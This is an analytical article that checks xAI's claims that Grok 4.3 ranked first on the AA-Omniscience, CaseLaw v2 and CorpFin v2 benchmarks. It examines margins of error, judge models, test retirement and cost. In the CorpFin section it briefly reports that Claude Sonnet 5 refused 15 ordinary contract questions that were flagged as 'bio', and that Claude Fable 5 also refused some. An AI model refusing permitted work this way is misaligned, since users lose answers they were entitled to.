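| Measure | Grok 4.3 | Leader on 24 April | Grok 4.3's place by mid-June |
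|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 18 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Fourth at best |
| Accuracy | 35% | GPT-5.5, 57% | Eighth at best |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | Grok 4.20 0309 v2, 17% | Fourth at best |

First place on a benchmark usually means the highest overall score, which here is the index. By that measure the claim is false, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (26) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (20) all scored higher. The footnote doesn't change this, since all three companies are major frontier labs.

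The second half of xAI's sentence suggests that the company meant the hallucination rate. If the claim covers every model on the leaderboard, it is still false. Two versions of Grok 4.20 had lower rates, at 17% and 22%. The earlier one set a record in March with a 78% non-hallucination rate, as The Decoder reported. On 20 May, four weeks before xAI's announcement, Cohere's Command A+ took first place with a hallucination rate of 14%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). The Tech Outlook relayed the claim of the lowest rate on the market, which was therefore already false when it was made.

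The claim holds if xAI was comparing Grok 4.3 only with the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That excludes Command A+, which none of those companies makes, and xAI's own Grok 4.20. The flagships' hallucination rates can be calculated from their accuracy and index scores. GPT-5.5 was right on 57% of the questions and had an index of 20, so it was wrong on 37%. Dividing that by the 43% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 86%. The same calculation gives about 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, using the 55% accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed in March.

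Anthropic had two newer models by mid-June. The only hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 36%, from aesthesia, a commenter on a copy of the forum Hacker News. Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65% in September and an index of at most 43, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 60% or more. Grok 4.3's rate was well below both.

If xAI meant all models from those labs, including small ones, Grok 4.3 may only have tied for first. In March, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku, with reasoning off, at 25% as well. The same list gave two older Claude Opus models 0%, almost certainly in error. Claude 4.1 Opus's accuracy of 36% and index of 4.8 in the paper imply a hallucination rate of about 49%.

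### How useful is a low hallucination rate?

As aesthesia pointed out, Grok 4.3's 25% rate covers only questions the model could not answer correctly, so it does not mean that a quarter of all its answers are false. The risk in everyday use also depends on how often people ask such questions. Most everyday questions are easier than these, and many products let the model search the web.

For someone reading an answer, it may be more useful to know how many right answers a model gives for each wrong one.

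| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 49% | 33 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.20 0309 v2 | about 27% | 17% | about 15 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35% | 25% | 18 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 86% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Command A+ | 9% | 14% | −4 | 0.7 |

Command A+ had the lowest hallucination rate of the five, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. It declined so many questions that its wrong answers were a small share of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost twice Grok 4.3's hallucination rate, but its answers were slightly more reliable than Grok 4.3's.

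Grok 4.3 looks better if wrong answers are penalized more heavily. If each one lost two points instead of one, GPT-5.5 would drop to −17, Grok 4.3 would score about 2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would still lead with 11. Grok 4.3 would overtake Gemini only if the penalty were more than about three and a half points. By then both models would have negative scores, and a user would be better off with a model that never answered. On these figures, Grok 4.3's caution was a good reason to choose it over GPT-5.5 for factual questions, but not over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

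This calculation assumes that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. A developer could tell Gemini to answer only when it was nearly certain, but AA-Omniscience does not measure how well a model would follow that instruction. All of its results come from one prompt, which already encourages models to decline.

### Version 1.1 and the new leaders

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. It removed saturated questions, leaving 3,000, and renamed the index the Net Score. Most models score lower on the new version because models tended to get the removed questions right. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index gives accuracy twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate, but the two had equal weight when Grok 4.3 came out.

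The firm had published a tenth of the original questions, so developers could have trained on them. There is little sign that this distorted the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed these leaders on 1 November. Claude Fable 5.1 appears twice for accuracy, at two effort settings.

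| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

xAI's claim is therefore no longer true even on the narrowest reading, since two Google models now have much lower hallucination rates than Grok 4.3's 25%. The 25% comes from the old version of the benchmark, but changing the questions probably has little effect on the hallucination rate, which ignores correct answers. Command A+ scored 14% on both versions.

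Gemini 4 Argon got its 4% hallucination rate partly by declining to answer many questions. Its Net Score was no higher than 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon declined less often. Its Net Score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, or roughly 13 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 2 for Grok 4.3.

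## Case law: Vals AI's CaseLaw v2

xAI's two remaining claims of first place come from Vals AI. The one about case law was true. Grok 4.3 scored 79.31% on CaseLaw v2, a test of reading Canadian court decisions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came second with 73.42%. But the test has only 104 questions, too few to rule out luck as the reason for that lead. Vals AI then retired the test, apparently within a month, so newer models never had a chance to do better.

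### Reading cases that someone else has found

Vals AI's *CaseLaw* describes a private set of questions about recent Canadian decisions that the firm built with the legal technology company Jurisage. The AI company AltaML (2022) says Jurisage began as its joint venture with the Canadian legal publisher Compass Law. Vals AI chose case law partly because developers can't easily train on it, since organisations with large collections in the US and Canada charge high fees and allow use only for legal purposes. In addition, most tests of legal AI cover only US law.

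The model gets the text of one or more decisions along with each question. Vals AI lists seven skills that the questions test: picking the most important cases for a query, using several documents, giving multi-part answers, calculating, reading tables, following a chronology and understanding legal terms of art. It has published outlines of two question types. One asks which of the supplied cases are the most relevant precedents for a situation. The other asks what something means in the supplied cases, and the answer must consist of excerpts without explanation.

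CaseLaw v2 therefore measures how well a model reads cases it is given. A lawyer doing research has to find the cases first, and a model that reads well may still miss an important decision when it has to search. *CanLegalRAGBench*, another benchmark on Canadian case law, includes the search, and its results depended on the design of the search system. CaseLaw v2 also does not test whether a model can advise a client. When AWS recommended Grok 4.3 for case law research in June, the CaseLaw score supported only the reading part of that work.

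Vals AI wanted decisions from after the models' training cutoff, so that no model could have seen them. Grok 4.3 could have, because its knowledge cutoff of December 2025 came four months after the test's launch. Any advantage was probably small, because every model is given the decision to read and the questions are secret.

### How an answer can fail

Vals AI's *CaseLaw Benchmark*, which describes the first version of the test, includes a complete example. In *R. v. Jones*, an Ontario court sentenced a man who had carried a handgun despite a weapons ban. The model was asked which mitigating factors the court considered and could answer only with excerpts. Vals AI expected two passages, one about the man's remorse and difficult upbringing and one about harsh conditions in custody.

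The answer Vals AI shows as incorrect contains both passages in full. It also quotes a third, in which the court calls the long wait for a pre-sentence report "also a mitigating factor". Vals AI does not explain the grade. The grader may have penalized the extra passage, or the answer key may have omitted a valid passage. Vals AI found during its quality checks that some models' answers were better than the human-written ones.

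This example shows how a careful answer can lose credit, but it does not show how many CaseLaw v2 grades are wrong, because v2 has new questions. Vals AI reports that models in both versions commonly failed by finding only some of the relevant passages and relying on general knowledge, although they were instructed to use the documents.

A judge model grades the answers. In November 2025, Vals AI replaced the outdated judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-5.1, which therefore graded its own answers too. If GPT-5.1 favoured its own answers, Grok 4.3's real lead was larger than the table shows. OpenAI's models took six of the top eight places, but GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini came 46th and 47th, so the judge can't have favoured the whole family strongly.

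The new judge may have been much stricter. When CaseLaw v2 launched in August 2025, GPT-4.1 led with 78.1%, according to Vals AI's *Updates* (2025). Vals AI's *Grok 4* reports an early score of 76.2% for Grok 4, which put it in third place. By May 2026, GPT-4.1's score was 69.88% and Grok 4's was 65.81%. The only changes Vals AI lists in between are the new judge and a switch to repeated runs. Repeating a test makes scores steadier but should not systematically lower them, so the judge is the more likely cause. Both scores fell by more than the 5.9 points that separate Grok 4.3 from GPT-5.1.

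### Older models ahead of newer flagships

Vals AI tested 54 models under the new judge. It ran Grok 4.3 at high reasoning effort, according to its page for the model. These are some of the results as of 4 May 2026.

| Rank | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 79.31% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 73.42% |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 69.88% |
| 4 | GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | 68.49% |
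| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 68.38% |
| 7 | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 66.24% |
| 9 | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 65.81% |
| 12 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 64.84% |
| 25 | GPT-4o | November 2024 | 59.70% |
| 38 | Grok 4.20 | Early 2026 | 54.45% |

GPT-4.1 scored higher than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.5, even though it is a year older and answers without a separate reasoning phase. It took under 7 seconds per question, compared with 25 for GPT-5.5 and 43 for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.1 beat its successors GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini beat GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.05%, almost 11 points less than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

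Chance explains part of this disorder. GPT-4.1 led GPT-5.5 by only 3.6 points, which is within the margin of error for a test this size. But if the test rewarded general ability, a year of rapid progress should have put GPT-5.5 well ahead. The test may depend more on copying all the right passages and nothing else than on legal reasoning, in which case a model would lose credit for adding a helpful explanation. Format matters on some of Vals AI's tests. In September 2025, the firm attributed much of the poor performance of Mistral's Magistral models to answers in the wrong format.

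Grok 4.3's own result is harder to explain. Its predecessor, Grok 4.20, scored 24.9 points lower, a gap far too large to be chance. The two models scored about the same on IFBench, so better instruction following in general is unlikely to be the cause. Greater caution about facts doesn't explain it either, because Grok 4.20 had the lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Grok 4.3 took four times as long per question as Grok 4.20, but other slow models scored poorly. xAI has not said what it changed.

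xAI's models had done well on these tests before. Grok 3 led the first version with 88.1%, and Grok 4, its successor, scored only 80.6%. A newer Grok model could thus do worse than an older one on that version too. For a company choosing a model, a high CaseLaw score is therefore evidence about this type of reading and little else. It is poor evidence that the model's successor will do as well.

Grok 4.3 was also cheap. Vals AI lists about 37,000 tokens per question, most of them presumably from the court documents. At xAI's prices, that costs 5 to 9 cents, depending on how many of the tokens were output. GPT-5.5 used about as many tokens but cost at least 18 cents per question because its prices were higher. A law firm with thousands of decisions to read would have had a good reason to try Grok 4.3, even if its lead over GPT-5.1 was luck.

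### A lead of about six questions

CaseLaw v2 has 300 validation questions and 104 test questions. Vals AI uses only test sets for its published scores, so the ranking is based on those 104 questions. A lead of 5.9 points is equivalent to about six questions.

If Vals AI had marked each answer simply right or wrong, the standard errors would be:

Grok 4.3: √(0.793 × 0.207/104) = 0.040, or 4.0 points

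GPT-5.1: √(0.734 × 0.266/104) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

difference: √(0.040² + 0.043²) = 0.059, or 5.9 points

The lead would be no larger than its standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in three.

However, the grading appears to be finer than one mark per question. With 104 questions and three runs, 247 correct answers out of 312 would give 79.17% and 248 would give 79.49%, so Grok 4.3 could not have scored 79.31%. All 54 scores in the table match fractions of 933 when rounded. Grok 4.3's score is 740/933 and GPT-5.1's is 685/933. Since 933 is 3 × 311, Vals AI probably ran the test three times and made 311 checks in each run, about three per question.

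This fits the pass rate described in Vals AI's software documentation, which is the share of all checks across all questions that a model passes. Suppose a test has four questions with two checks each, and a model passes both checks on two questions, one on the third and none on the last. Its pass rate is 5/8, or 62.5%, although it answered only half of the questions completely.

If CaseLaw scores are pass rates on individual checks, Grok 4.3 could have answered fewer than 79% of the questions completely. With three checks per question and failures spread at random, it would have answered about half of them completely (0.793³ = 0.50). The true share is probably higher, because a model that misreads a case is likely to fail several checks at once. Vals AI has not published the share of complete answers for CaseLaw, which would matter more than the pass rate to a lawyer who needs every relevant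 passage.

More checks make the score more precise only to the extent that checks on the same question are independent. Comparing the models question by question would also reduce the error. Without per-question results, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of a single score.

| Assumption | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
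|---|---|---|
| 104 independent questions, scores treated separately | 5.9 points | 1.0 |
| 104 independent questions, paired | About 4.2 points | 1.4 |
| 311 independent checks, scores treated separately | 3.4 points | 1.7 |
| 311 independent checks, paired | About 2.4 points | 2.5 |

Only the last line passes the usual threshold of 1.96, and it assumes, unrealistically, that all the checks are independent. Averaging three runs reduces these errors somewhat. Grok 4.3 was probably better than GPT-5.1 on this kind of question, but the evidence doesn't meet the usual standard. Its 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 is better supported, at 2.1 times the standard error even under the least favourable assumption.

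Vals AI introduced repeated runs in February 2026 "to reduce error". Averaging several runs reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but not the effect of which questions were chosen. If a model always passed the same 247 checks and always failed the other 64, every run would give the same score. The standard error, which Vals AI calculates for CaseLaw from the spread between runs, would then be zero, but the model might still score several points higher or lower on another 104 questions about other cases.

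The US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected accuracy on the wider pool those questions came from. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error, and NIST found that two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for xAI to say that Grok 4.3 ranked first on CaseLaw, but a law firm with its own cases needs to know generalized accuracy.

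### Retired at 79%

Vals AI has since archived CaseLaw v2, saying that performance has saturated and that it no longer runs the test on new models. The archive notice is undated, but Vals AI probably stopped running the test in May. The results date from 4 May, four days after Vals AI announced its evaluation of Grok 4.3. The table includes Mistral Medium 3.5, which Vals AI reported on 1 May, but not Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were both available by the end of that month.

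It is odd to call CaseLaw v2 saturated when its top score was 79%. Vals AI replaced the first version when models were scoring almost 90%, and presented version 2 as harder because no model exceeded 80%, which was still true when it retired version 2. The archived description refers to "significant room for improvement", though some of this text is out of date, since it also names GPT-5.1 as the most accurate model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, also described the results before Grok 4.3 as leaving "meaningful room for improvement".

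Li and colleagues, who invested in Vals AI, say a benchmark has served its purpose once every system scores nearly perfectly. CaseLaw v2 never reached that point. Akhtar and colleagues put more weight on whether a test can still separate the best models. Their saturation index gives a rough check of this. Without Grok 4.3, first place led fifth by 7.0 points, and the index for a test of 104 questions was 0.89. With Grok 4.3, the lead grew to 10.9 points and the index fell to 0.73, so its result made the test less saturated by this measure.

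Vals AI has given no fuller explanation, but its results suggest two. The first is that scores had stopped improving with new models. Before Grok 4.3, only GPT-5.1 had beaten the year-old GPT-4.1, and most flagships scored between 62% and 69%. A test is of little use for tracking progress if better models don't score higher on it, even when scores are far from 100%. The second is that the highest reachable score may be well below 100%. If the answer key contains more cases like *R. v. Jones*, or GPT-5.1 rejects good answers, then 79% could be close to the limit. Outsiders can't check this while the questions and answers remain private.

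On 17 June, xAI again advertised Grok 4.3's first place on Vals AI's Case Law benchmark, which it described as a measure of "complex document understanding". The description was fair and the ranking was correct, but xAI did not mention that the results were six weeks old or that Vals AI had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had come out since. The table also lacks Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, so the results don't show whether xAI's later models kept Grok 4.3's unusual strength in reading court decisions.

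## Corporate finance: Vals AI's CorpFin v2

xAI's claim to lead in corporate finance comes from CorpFin v2, a test in which models answer questions about long loan contracts. Grok 4.3 did rank first when xAI made the claim in early May 2026, with 68.53% to GPT-5.5's 68.42%. But that lead amounts to about three answers out of 2,574, which makes it a statistical tie. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place by a much wider margin on 9 June, eight days before xAI advertised Grok 4.3's rank again.

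### Questions about one kind of contract

A large company that arranges a line of credit with a bank signs a credit agreement, which often runs to more than 200 pages. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) explains that financial analysts, lawyers and academics wrote questions and answers about these agreements. The published scores come from 858 secret questions on 43 agreements. Vals AI also sells 340 questions on 17 other agreements, which customers may use to improve their own models. A developer could therefore improve its model with very similar material without seeing the test, though there is no evidence that xAI did.

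Each model answers every question three times, with a different part of the agreement each time.

| Form | What the model gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pages | Only the few pages needed for the answer | Understanding the passage |
| Shared pages | About 80 pages that include the answer and may start in the middle of the agreement | Finding the passage without the whole structure |
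| Longest fit | As much of the agreement as the model can take in, from the first page | Finding the passage in a very long text |

Comparing a model's results on the three forms shows whether it fails to understand the contract or to find the right place in it. According to Vals AI's *CorpFin (v2) Benchmark*, an early account of the results from 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini was one of the two best models when given the exact pages but did poorly on the longest texts. It tended to lose track of the question when about 150,000 tokens of contract followed it.

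Grok 4.3's context window of one million tokens probably gave it little advantage over other recent models. At 1,500 pages per million tokens, a 200-page agreement takes up only about 133,000 tokens. Vals AI (2026) noted in July that Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, has a window of 256,000 tokens. Inkling got one more answer right than Grok 4.3.

The easiest questions ask for a fact, such as the name of the borrower's lawyers. Others require a calculation or a definition from another part of the agreement. Some call for an opinion, such as whether the agreement adjusts the company's earnings in an unusual way. Other questions use trade jargon that rarely appears in the agreement itself. One asks about a "Chewy blocker", a clause that stops a subsidiary from escaping its obligations for the group's debt.

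In Vals AI's published example, the model has to find the highest "Total Net Leverage Ratio" at which the company may make unlimited "RPs" and investments. RPs are restricted payments, such as dividends. The ratio is usually debt minus cash, divided by yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The correct answer is 3.25 to 1.00, so a company with $100 million in such earnings could pay unlimited dividends with net debt of $300 million, but not with $350 million. The question is hard because a long agreement can contain several similar tables, only one of which has the right figure.

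Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers. It does not seem to favour its own answers much, since its best score, 61.97%, ranks 50th.

xAI describes CorpFin v2 as a test of document understanding, which is more accurate than the name "corporate finance". Corporate finance includes valuing companies, planning mergers, issuing shares and forecasting cash flow, and CorpFin v2 tests these only where a loan contract touches on them. It also doesn't test searching, because the model always receives the text.

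### A lead of three answers

Vals AI does not explain how it combines the three forms, but the leading scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,574 (3 × 858), allowing for rounding differences of a hundredth of a point. These were the top three in early May.

| Model | Score | Correct answers out of 2,574 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 68.53% | 1,764 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 68.42% | 1,761 |
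| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 68.26% | 1,757 |

If all 2,574 answers were independent, the standard error of Grok 4.3's score would be:

√(0.685 × 0.315/2,574) = 0.009, or 0.9 points

Vals AI appears to use this formula, which gives an error of 0.93 points for Grok 4.6 on CorpFin v2, where the model ranked 21st. Vals AI's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports the same error for an unnamed test on which the model also ranked 21st.

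The true error is larger, because a model that misunderstands a clause will often get all three versions of the question wrong. If the three answers were always right or wrong together, the test would have only 858 independent results:

√(0.685 × 0.315/858) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead on this test needs to be about 2 to 3 points to be good evidence of a real difference, but Grok 4.3 led by only 0.11 points.

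Question-by-question results might have shown that a small lead was real on other tests, but they could not do so here. In the best case for Grok 4.3, it got three answers right that GPT-5.5 got wrong, and the two models had the same result on every other question. The standard error of the difference would then be √3 ≈ 1.7 answers, so the three-answer lead would be about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Any further disagreement between the models would make the standard error larger.

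Rerunning the test could also have changed the order. In 2025, Vals AI saw the results of OpenAI's models vary by 1 to 2% even at a fixed temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers.

The choice of judge matters even more. In November 2025, Vals AI replaced its judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five models have scores from before the change that can be compared with their scores in the final table.

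| Model | Score in 2025, old judge | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 73.4% | 66.05% | −7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.2% | 63.05% | −8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | 68.4% | 59.83% | −8.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 65.5% | 60.41% | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 54.12% | −9.1 |

The new judge is the only grading change Vals AI lists, so it probably caused most of the drop. It also moved Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp from 2.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.6 points behind. With another judge, or even different instructions for the same judge, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.5 could easily have come first in May.

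### The price of the same accuracy

Several models tied on accuracy, so price and speed are better reasons to choose between them. The table compares the models that finished within a point of Grok 4.3. Its cost estimates use the prices and average number of tokens per question that Vals AI lists for each model. They assume every token was input, which is cheaper than output, so the real costs were somewhat higher.

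| Model | Score | Minimum cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 68.57% | 8 cents | 29 seconds |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.53% | 10 cents | 36 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.42% | 40 cents | 23 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.26% | 5 cents | 81 seconds |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68.10% | 2 cents | 24 seconds |
| Qwen 3 Max Thinking | 68.03% | 10 cents | 121 seconds |

In May, Grok 4.3 matched GPT-5.5's accuracy at about a quarter of the cost but took 50% longer to answer. Kimi K2.5 cost half as much as Grok 4.3 but took more than twice as long. Grok 4.3 was a sensible compromise for a bank with thousands of questions about old loan contracts.

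By August, Grok 4.3 was poor value. MiniMax-M3 scored less than half a point lower, but it was a third faster and cost a quarter as much, at about 2 cents per question. Even at the doubled price that Vals AI listed in October, it would have cost only 5 cents. Inkling Small also cost about 2 cents per question, and it scored a point higher than Grok 4.3.

None of these models is accurate enough to use without checking its answers. Grok 4.3 got 810 of 2,574 answers wrong, almost one in three, and a lender who misreads a limit on dividends or new debt can lose a lot of money.

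### First place until 9 June

Vals AI stopped updating the leaderboard on 12 August. In the final table, Grok 4.3 is eighth out of 134 entries.

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | 73.19% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 71.83% |
| 3 | Kimi K3 | 71.56% |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 71.29% |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 70.94% |
| 6 | Inkling Small | 69.62% |
| 7 | Inkling | 68.57% |
| 8 | Grok 4.3 | 68.53% |
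| 9 | GPT-5.5 | 68.42% |

Claude Fable 5 was the first of the seven models to overtake Grok 4.3. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported on 9 June, the day the model was released, that it had taken first place on CorpFin v2 with 71.83%. The other six came out later. Grok 4.3 had therefore held first place for 40 days.

Claude Fable 5 led by 3.3 points, or 85 answers. That is at least twice the standard error even if the three forms of each question count as one, so this change at the top was probably not luck. Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused, but this mainly affected four other tests.

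On 17 June, xAI again advertised first place in corporate finance, but the claim was false. It would have been false even if xAI had limited it to major frontier labs, as it did with two other claims, because Anthropic is one of those labs and its model ranked higher. xAI may simply have reused its wording from May.

### Newer models below older ones

xAI's own later models did worse than Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 scored 67.41% and Grok 4.6 only 66.16%, although Grok 4.6 was 23 points ahead of Grok 4.3 on the Intelligence Index and sixth of 46 on the Vals Index, Vals AI's own composite score. The cheap Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, scored 66.90% and so finished ahead of Grok 4.6 as well.

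Other companies also had newer or larger models finish below their older or smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.38%, 4 points below the older GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6 finished below Kimi K2.5, and Inkling below its smaller sibling. Inkling still finished above most of the models that had beaten it on the Vals Index in July, where it ranked 30th of 43.

Some of these gaps could be chance. Grok 4.5 and Inkling trail by only about a point, and Grok 4.6's deficit of 2.4 points is borderline. GPT-5.6 Sol's deficit is less likely to be chance because it is at least 2.5 times the standard error. General ability matters over the whole table, where the newest Claude models are at the top and small models from 2024 are at the bottom. It matters much less among good models, and 37 entries finished within 5 points below Grok 4.3.

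One possible reason is that the grading counts cautious answers as mistakes. In 2025, Vals AI noticed that small models did surprisingly well on the shared pages. Larger models without reasoning more often expressed doubt or refused to answer because they had only an extract, though a lawyer might prefer an answer that expresses doubt. Most recent models reason before they answer, so this may explain less of the current ranking.

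Safety filters can also lower a model's score. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model refused 15 of 858 questions, mostly because they were flagged as "bio". If Vals AI counted these refusals as wrong answers, the model lost up to 1.7 points, many times Grok 4.3's lead in May.

### Replaced by a spreadsheet test in August

Vals AI replaced CorpFin v2 in its index with its new Excel Modeling Benchmark on 13 August 2026, according to the change log in its *Vals Index* (2026). Li and colleagues, who published their article that day, date the replacement to May. This is almost certainly a mistake, as Vals AI was still adding CorpFin v2 results in June, July and August. Its May changes to the index included removing CaseLaw v2 and adopting a new version of Finance Agent, another finance test, and Li and colleagues may have confused one of these with the later change. CorpFin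 v2 was therefore still in use when xAI advertised its rank on the test in June.

Vals AI retired the test because scores on it had saturated. The best score was only 73% and had risen by almost 5 points since April, so scores were still improving. But the test separated the leading models poorly. If it is treated as a test of 858 questions, its value on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. A perfect score may also be impossible, because questions that ask for an opinion may have no single right answer.

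The new test covers building financial models instead of reading contracts. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), an agent gets a business scenario and a set of files, and has to produce a working spreadsheet, for example to value a company or plan a buyout. Each task would take a human expert at least five hours. The agent does every task in two ways. In one, it fills in an empty template, and its score is the share of graded cells that contain the right value. In the other, it builds the spreadsheet from scratch, and a judge model checks the numbers, formulas and layout against a rubric.

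By 20 October, Grok 4.3 had scored 18.39% on this test, ranking 72nd out of 77 models. The pairs of models that finished in a surprising order on CorpFin v2 all finished in the opposite order on this one.

| Model | CorpFin v2 | Excel Modeling Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 68.53% | 18.39% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.16% | 62.73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.42% | 64.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.38% | 72.34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.26% | 28.47% |
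| Kimi K2.6 | 66.74% | 57.85% |
| Inkling Small | 69.62% | 31.76% |
| Inkling | 68.57% | 38.36% |

Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 tied at reading credit agreements, but GPT-5.5 scored three and a half times as high at building spreadsheets. When Grok 4.3 built a spreadsheet from scratch, it passed 47% of the formula checks but only 20% of the number checks. A formula can refer to the right cells and still give a wrong result if one of those cells is wrong, and in a long chain of calculations the error carries into every later step. With a template, Grok 4.3 got 6.8% of the cells right.

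It also spent only four and a half minutes per task, compared with 15 for GPT-5.5 and 53 for Grok 4.6, and may have stopped before checking its results. A finance department that chose Grok 4.3 because of xAI's claim would have found it competent at reading loan contracts but very weak at financial modelling.

### xAI's search for bankers

On 16 March, six weeks before Grok 4.3 came out, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported that xAI had advertised for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to train its models. Their work would include teaching Grok about leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. These loans come with credit agreements like those in CorpFin v2, so the specialists could have helped Grok 4.3 with the test.

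Nobody has shown that they did. Grok 4.3 scored 4.9 points higher than its predecessor, Grok 4.20, a real improvement, but xAI has not said what caused it. Six weeks is also little time to hire people, collect their work and train a model on it, although xAI may have employed others like them earlier.

Grok models had done well on this test long before the advertisements. Grok 4 ranked second of 45 models in 2025 (Vals AI, 2025), and Vals AI ranked Grok 4 Fast third that September. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which had more time to benefit from the new staff, scored lower than Grok 4.3.

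The recruits were also supposed to teach Grok financial modelling, at which Grok 4.3 was among the worst models that Vals AI tested. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 did far better, scoring 52.91% and 62.73% on the spreadsheet test. If the hiring had a large effect, it more likely appeared in those scores than in Grok 4.3's CorpFin score. But the two newer models also improved greatly at other office work, so the experts' contribution is unclear even for them.

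## Grok 4.3 on the other Vals AI tests and in a simulated business

In the two Vals AI tests that Grok 4.3 led at launch, the testers give the model the text that contains the answer. Grok 4.3 did much worse when it had to find the material itself, write software, prove theorems or keep a business running. By November 2026, Vals AI's profile of the model ranked it on 20 other tests, and it was in the bottom half on 15 of them. Many of the models above it came out later, but in May it was already behind in coding, mathematics and financial research.

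### The Vals Index

Vals AI combines several of its tests into the Vals Index, a weighted average that is supposed to reflect how much economically valuable work a model could do. Each industry's weight depends on its share of US gross domestic product. Vals AI calls this a "vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy.

The current version covers four industries, and each industry's score is the plain average of its tests. Vals AI then takes a weighted average of the industry scores, with weights of 8.0 for finance, 5.6 for coding, 1.2 for law and 0.5 for tax.

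Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 21 November 2026. It averaged 73.5% in finance, 78.2% in coding and 25.6% in law, and scored 32.1% in tax:

(8.0 × 73.5 + 5.6 × 78.2 + 1.2 × 25.6 + 0.5 × 32.1)/15.3 = 70.1

A model can therefore come first with poor results in law and tax, because finance and coding have 89% of the weight.

When Grok 4.3 came out, the weights were 2.0 for finance, 1.4 for coding and 0.3 for law. Vals AI has changed the tests six times since then.

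| Date in 2026 | Finance | Coding | Law and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | CorpFin v2, Finance Agent | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | CaseLaw v2 |
| 4 May | No change | Vibe Code Bench added | CaseLaw v2 removed |
| 13 May | Finance Agent v2 replaces the older version | No change | None |
| 27 May | No change | Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaces 2.0 | None |
| 13 August | Excel Modeling Benchmark replaces CorpFin v2 | Code Migration replaces SWE-bench Verified | Legal Research Bench and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark added |
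| 25 September | No change | Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaces 2.1 | Tax Agent Bench added |
| 19 October | Finance Agent v2.1 replaces v2 | No new test | No new test |

In SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs in real software. In Vibe Code Bench, they build a complete working application, and in Code Migration, they rewrite a program in another programming language.

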